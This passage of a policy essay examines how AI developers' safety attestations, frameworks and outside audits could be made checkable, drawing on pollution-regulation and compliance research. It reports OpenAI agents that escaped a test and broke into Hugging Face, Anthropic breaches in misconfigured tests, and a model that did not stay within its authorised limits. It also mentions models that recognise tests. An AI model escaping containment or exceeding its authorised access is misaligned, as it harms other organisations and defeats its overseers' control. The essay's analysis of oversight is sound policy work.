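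OpenAI's framework promised safeguards against misalignment when the company used a model internally on a large scale. After the July incident, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented them. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute concerned the same safeguards. We can't conclude that following the Midas Project's reading of the framework would have prevented the break-in, because the incident involved other models and nobody has shown that the safeguards would have stopped them.

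In both the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, a written commitment to contain a model was of little use without someone checking whether the containment had worked. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's breaches occurred in misconfigured tests dating back to April, but Anthropic did not disclose them until 30 July.

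In August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. The amendment would close a gap in the law, and a clear duty to monitor would be easier to audit than a promise to manage risk appropriately. OpenAI can also write that duty into its own framework without waiting for the legislature.

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, although OpenAI also let outside investigators examine the Hugging Face attack. A developer that searches its logs carefully will find and report more incidents than one that doesn't look. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore appear worse than competitors whose models did the same thing unnoticed, just as a company that reports a weakness in its financial controls can look worse than one that keeps quiet about its own.

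### Releases that developers delayed or stopped

Developers sometimes hold a model back. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in its Preparedness Framework. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began a limited release two days later, with a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests. The threshold, which OpenAI had written down in advance, seems to have affected how people could use the model and who got access to it.

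OpenAI shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also said that his company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, 2026).

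These decisions cost money, so they are better evidence of sincerity than another policy document. They also count against the Midas Project's claim that companies set safety aside when they have a product to ship. But it is hard to know how much the documented process contributed. By the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the company had been through the Hugging Face break-in and faced a Senate inquiry. Its managers might have stopped the release even without a written framework.

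The companies could help settle this by publishing the threshold each model had to meet, when they set it and the test result that led to the decision. The framework probably mattered if a model failed a test whose pass mark the developer had fixed months earlier, but if managers first decided that a release was too risky and then looked for a clause to justify it, they mainly used the framework to explain the decision. Outsiders would also need to know which models came close to the limit and were still released, since companies have more reason to announce a cautious decision than a narrow pass.

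## What makes an attestation reduce risk

Lawmakers imposed vague duties on polluting factories long before they considered them for AI developers. The results have been more encouraging than those of hiring audits or AI frameworks, and they give some idea of when a vague duty changes behavior.

### Plans for toxic chemicals

In the 1990s, 14 American states passed laws that made factories review how they used toxic chemicals and draw up goals and procedures for reducing the risk. This approach, which regulators call management-based regulation, does not specify how much pollution a factory must cut or which equipment it must buy. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared how releases changed in states with and without such laws. Plants covered by the laws reduced their total releases by more and were more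 likely to practise source reduction, which means creating less of the pollutant in the first place.

A plan can change a factory even if nobody enforces it. Suppose an engineer at the paint factory has to write one and finds that $20,000 worth of solvent evaporates from open vats every year. Lids would cost $5,000 and pay for themselves in three months. Her managers don't need a regulator to tell them to buy the lids. An AI developer that looks for ways to misuse its model may also find some cheap improvements, but a safeguard against biological weapons doesn't usually save it money.

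Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, examined a broader group of state pollution-prevention programmes, which included technical advice, grants, awards and reporting fees. They followed nearly 6,500 factories from 1988 to 2003 and estimated that the programmes cut the average factory's releases by 11 to 15 percent. This suggests that fairly gentle programmes can have a worthwhile effect, though it is not an estimate of what the planning laws did.

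These studies share some weaknesses. The factories report their own releases, and they don't have to report a chemical if they use less than a set amount, so researchers have to check, as Bennear did, whether factories have started reporting fewer chemicals. Total pounds can also mislead, because a factory could replace a ton of mild solvent with a few pounds of something much more poisonous. States that pass such laws may also be the ones where neighbours and customers were already pressing factories to clean up.

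Bui and Kapon pointed out that researchers often disagree even about the same programme. They suspected that some had credited voluntary programmes with reductions that the Clean Air Act had forced, since that law covered about half of all reported releases by weight.

In a result relevant to vague attestations, Bui and Kapon found that factories changed their releases in response to filing fees and penalties for not reporting, but only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. Some states had set targets for cutting toxic releases or hazardous waste by 30 to 80 percent, with no penalty for missing them. Even a precise target puts little pressure on factories if they face no consequences for ignoring it.

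### When companies keep their promises

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied whether American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment.

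Surveillance and threats give a manager different reasons to act. If an inspector could arrive in any month, the manager has a reason to keep checking the filters. If a regulator threatens to fine the factory unless it adopts a programme, the manager mainly has a reason to adopt one, and may lose interest once the threat has gone. It is also possible that regulators threaten the facilities with the worst managers, who would have broken a voluntary promise too.

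Short and Toffel found that facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through on promises to self-regulate, but regulators are most tempted to demand promises from these facilities. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. The facilities they studied were subject to a long-established law with an experienced regulator, and no AI developer is in that position yet.

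Parker and Nielsen's survey of 999 Australian businesses gives more detail on what enforcement changes. The businesses answered 21 yes-or-no questions, each about a part of a compliance programme. Ninety-one percent said they had a clear system for handling customers' complaints, which is useful to a business whatever the law requires. Only 17 percent had outside professionals systematically check for breaches, and 12 percent had disciplined an employee for breaking the compliance policy in the previous five years. Nearly half had no more than a quarter of the 21 parts, and about 6 percent had more than three-quarters.

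Parker and Nielsen found that, after allowing for size and industry, businesses the regulator had investigated in the previous six years tended to have more training, more reporting by managers and more measurement of compliance. Investigation made no significant difference to complaints handling. Managers' values did little to explain which businesses had fuller programmes.

The survey was conducted only once, so it cannot show what a business was like before the investigation. The regulator also nearly always demanded a compliance programme when it settled a case, so part of the association must come from businesses doing what they had agreed to do. One lawyer told Parker and Nielsen that companies revamped their programmes after trouble with the regulator to minimise the penalty.

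The Australian survey mostly measured whether businesses had the parts of a compliance programme, while Short and Toffel looked at whether facilities went on to comply, and found that promises made under threat were less reliable. The two findings are compatible, because an investigation may well produce a fuller programme that decays once the investigators leave. Facebook accepted its 2019 privacy order under heavy threat, so Short and Toffel's evidence suggests its promises were less likely to be reliable. The order's repeated assessments are the part most likely to help.

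### What an oath does to the signer

These studies treat the company as making the promise. A person must also sign an attestation, and psychologists have tested whether signing or taking an oath makes people more honest.

In one of the largest experiments of this kind, Janis Zickfeld and colleagues had more than 21,000 people in Britain and the United States play an online game in which they earned money, reported their income and paid tax on whatever they reported. Most first took one of 21 oaths, and a comparison group took none. Ten oaths increased tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no clear effect. Oaths tended to work better if they named the specific behaviour, such as reporting one's income honestly.

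A regulator should not expect much from moving the signature box to the top of its form. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar and three colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed a form before filling it in rather than after. Part of their evidence came from a car insurer whose customers reported their own mileage. In 2020 the same five researchers, with two others, published six further experiments that found no such effect. The next year, outside analysts presented strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the original article.

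The tax game's relevance to a corporate signer depends on what she knows. A player knows exactly what she earned and decides whether to lie about it. A chief executive who signs for six pump factories may believe a false statement, and an oath of honesty cannot correct an error she doesn't know about. The plant controller who suspects that the pumps are unsellable is much more like the player. If the experiment has a lesson for companies, it probably concerns the forms that people like her sign, which could include questions about whether she has counted the pumps and found buyers for them.

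The comparison is rough even for her. The players risked small sums, had no boss and took the oath once. She signs every quarter, her career may depend on the answer, and by the tenth quarter she may have stopped reading the words. A 5-point improvement in a game might not carry over to her job. An employer could test this by giving half its plants a specific form and half a general one, then sending auditors to check a random sample of the answers.

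### The case for leaving a standard vague

Since rules cost more to write and standards cost more to use, Kaplow's choice between them turns largely on how often people will use the law. A rule becomes worthwhile after enough uses:

uses needed = extra cost of writing the rule ÷ saving per use

Suppose a rule costs $2 million more to write than a standard and saves $5,000 in advice and argument per use. It recovers the extra cost after 400 uses. Inspectors test many tank valves, so the valve rule soon reaches that number. A rule on containing the most advanced AI models might apply to 12 developers that each release three models a year, or 36 uses a year. It would take about 11 years to break even, and by then developers would probably have changed how they build the models.

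The answer depends heavily on how much the rule saves per release. If each argument about whether a model's safeguards are "adequate" costs $200,000, the same rule pays for itself after ten releases. The calculation also leaves out the harm that each approach fails to prevent, which for AI could matter far more than lawyers' fees.

Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* against fixed rules for AI. AI models differ widely in how they work and what people use them for, they change quickly, and developers know more about them than regulators do. A precise rule can also fail to achieve its purpose. For example, a law might try to prevent discrimination by banning developers from using any data on race. A model could still learn to discriminate using zip codes, which correlate with race in the US. The ban may even make discrimination worse if it stops developers from checking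 how their models treat different groups.

Coglianese and Crum want the law to require AI developers to manage the risks themselves, with people supervising the technology throughout. They compare this to a leash, which lets a dog explore but only works while somebody holds the handle. They would still accept some precise tests. For instance, a braking system that uses AI could reasonably have to pass the same performance test as any other brake.

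Bennear's results support them, because the planning laws left the details to the factories and pollution still fell. But a duty of human supervision is easy to satisfy on paper. Coglianese and Crum describe a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving car killed a woman crossing the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software could not classify her. The human driver, who was meant to take over if the system failed, was allegedly watching television on her phone. The operator could have truthfully certified that a person was supervising the car.

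A law could require the operator to state how it checks drivers' attention, how often the check found them distracted and which trips it did not monitor. The legislature would then not have to decide in advance how much attention is enough. A fixed rule, such as requiring a driver to look at the road for at least 95 percent of each trip, would become outdated and wouldn't guarantee that she was looking at the right moment.

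### From "adequate safeguards" to something checkable

The same approach could work for AI. The law could leave the developer's duty broad but require a signed statement of specific facts, with a list of exceptions and an account of what the developer did not test. Exceptions have a precedent in New York, where financial firms must acknowledge material non-compliance if they can't certify that they complied.

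Suppose a developer must sign a clause about biological weapons. The table starts with a vague version and adds one statement at a time. All the figures are invented.

| Statement | What could prove it false | How it could be true only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| **Vague version:** "The model has adequate safeguards against helping people make biological weapons." | Very little, perhaps not even a disaster | A lawyer finds a meaning of "adequate" that fits the existing safeguards |
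| **Tests run:** "From 2 to 13 March, 12 biologists made 2,000 attempts to obtain such help from the version we released." | Logs with different dates or numbers, or tests of another version | The biologists asked easy questions or had no experience of attacking AI models |
| **Results:** "They succeeded 14 times under the scoring rules in the annex." | An outsider who scores the same answers and gets a different total | The rules count only complete instructions as a success |
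| **Known failures:** "We know of three methods that still defeat the safeguards, described in the annex." | An earlier email about a fourth method | Managers avoid asking the people who would know of others |
| **Untested risks:** "We did not test in languages other than English, or test copies that users had trained further." | A record of such a test, which the developer left out | The list is so long and general that it covers everything |
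| **Access:** "The assessor chose 500 of the attempts and read all the logs. We refused access to the model's internal signals." | The assessor's own record of what it asked for and received | The assessor had the logs but only two days to read them |

The vague version requires only the signer's verdict, while the later ones require facts from which somebody else could reach one. Fourteen successes in 2,000 attempts is a rate of 0.7 percent. Even at that low rate, if each attempt has an independent chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has about a 50 percent chance of getting through at least once. A regulator who knows this can ask whether the developer blocks users after repeated attempts, a question that someone who has read only "adequate safeguards" wouldn't know to ask.

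Even if the safeguards blocked all 2,000 attempts, they might still fail occasionally. If each attempt independently had a 0.15 percent chance of getting past them, there would be about a 5 percent chance that they would block all 2,000. That calculation covers only the kinds of attack the biologists tried, so the list of untested risks matters as much as the score.

Known failures are probably the hardest thing to attest to well. A developer that has to state "We know of three methods" has a reason not to learn of a fourth, just as a chief executive who certifies accounts to the best of her knowledge has a reason not to look for errors. The statement could also list the people the signer asked. If she has to declare that she asked all 12 biologists and the head of security, an outsider can ask them what they told her.

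The person who signs an attestation also needs a reason to be frank. Among American companies that restated their financial statements, those that had reported weak controls were more likely to be sued than those that had certified effective ones. If a list of known failures mainly helps people sue the developer, the developer's lawyers will keep the list short. The penalty should therefore be much higher for a failure the developer knew about and concealed than for one it disclosed. But disclosure should not excuse everything, or a developer could release a dangerous model without penalty as long as it described the danger accurately.

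The law should keep the vague duty alongside the detailed statement, because a developer that had tested nothing could truthfully sign "we ran no tests". A regulator needs the power to say that this is not good enough, and a word such as "adequate" gives it that power without fixing the number of tests in advance.

The detailed statement can turn into a checklist too. If the first developer to satisfy the regulator used 12 biologists and 2,000 attempts, others will be tempted to copy those numbers for years, even if attackers have found new methods. The assessor could reduce this risk by choosing some new tests for each model. Some of the detail would have to stay confidential, because a public list of ways to defeat the safeguards would help the people they are meant to stop. The regulator and the assessor could see the whole annex, while the public could see only the number and severity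 of the failures it lists.

### Grading the assessor's access

The reliability of the detailed statement depends on what the assessor could see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information and products. When developers give more access, they usually do so under private contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would indicate how much confidence readers should place in an audit's findings.

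AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice and is the recommended starting point for all developers of the most capable models. AAL-2 is the proposed near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. An auditor at that level would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the highest level, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company.

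The levels of assurance would address the complaint that the White House accord leaves readers unable to tell a thorough assessment from a shallow one. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can yet provide the strongest kind of assurance, so a regime that required it today would get documents that falsely claim to provide it.

Several of their other proposals address failures that have already happened. They want audits to cover models a company uses only internally, as well as public products. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a test, so an audit of released products alone could easily have missed the danger. They want auditors to set their own criteria, which PwC did not do at Facebook. They also want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. If the developer in the invented clause retrained its model in May,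 nobody should rely on the March results in June.

An assurance level describes the audit, though, not whether the model is safe. An auditor could reach AAL-2 and conclude that the safeguards were terrible. A developer would be tempted to advertise the level and leave out the conclusion. An audit may also concentrate on one area, and a reader would learn little about the risk of biological weapons from a thorough check of the company's defences against theft. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope and conclusions as well as its level. A regulator could forbid developers to quote the level without the scope and conclusions.

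Even if deception by the company is ruled out, the company can still be wrong about how its model will behave, especially if the model can recognise a test. The highest level would make the clause's statement about "known failures" much more trustworthy, but it would help less with failures that nobody at the company has found.

The proposal is only a design so far, and no results show that audits at higher levels prevent more harm. A useful trial would have two teams separately audit the same developer at AAL-2. If one team found serious problems that the other missed, AAL-2 audits would not justify the confidence the level is meant to represent.

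The paper's contributors include people from METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models and could gain work from a larger audit industry. They are also among the people who know most about the subject. The paper warns that auditing could degenerate into box-ticking, and it calls for disclosure of financial ties, terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and experiments with other ways of paying. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, is one option. It also proposes a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the PCAOB. This may be its best-supported recommendation, because critical PCAOB inspections led auditors to find more of their clients' weak controls.

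### Checking attestations against later failures

Once a regulator has collected a few years of detailed statements, it can compare them with what went wrong afterwards. The measure is the early-disclosure share from the research on section 404, but it counts failures instead of companies:

disclosed share = later-discovered failures that an earlier attestation had disclosed ÷ all later-discovered failures

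Suppose that over two years people discover 25 serious failures in models covered by attestations. The developers had listed five of them as known failures. Another four fell within specific testing gaps that the developers had disclosed, and the attestations did not mention the other 16 at all. The disclosed share is 20 percent if the regulator counts only known failures, and 36 percent if it includes the gaps. The regulator should publish both figures, because a developer can raise the second just by listing more gaps.

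The regulator would have to decide beforehand what counts as a serious failure, and somebody other than the developer would have to judge whether an attestation had disclosed it. A disclosed gap should count only if it was specific enough to show a reader where to look for the failure. For example, "We did not test whether our agents could get out of the evaluation network" would have been a useful warning before the break-in at Hugging Face, but "We cannot test for every risk" should get no credit.

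If a developer finds more failures by looking harder, the regulator should not punish it. The regulator could calculate the share of failures disclosed separately for those that researchers, customers, victims or other outsiders found first, since developers have less control over those. The numbers will also be small. With ten failures, one more disclosure raises the share by 10 percentage points, so the regulator would do better to combine data from several developers and years than to fine a company over a single figure.

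Like the section 404 figure, the share leaves out problems that were disclosed and fixed in time, so it could drop to zero even when the attestations work well. The regulator should therefore also count disclosed failures that developers fixed before any harm occurred, and have an assessor retest a sample to confirm the repairs.
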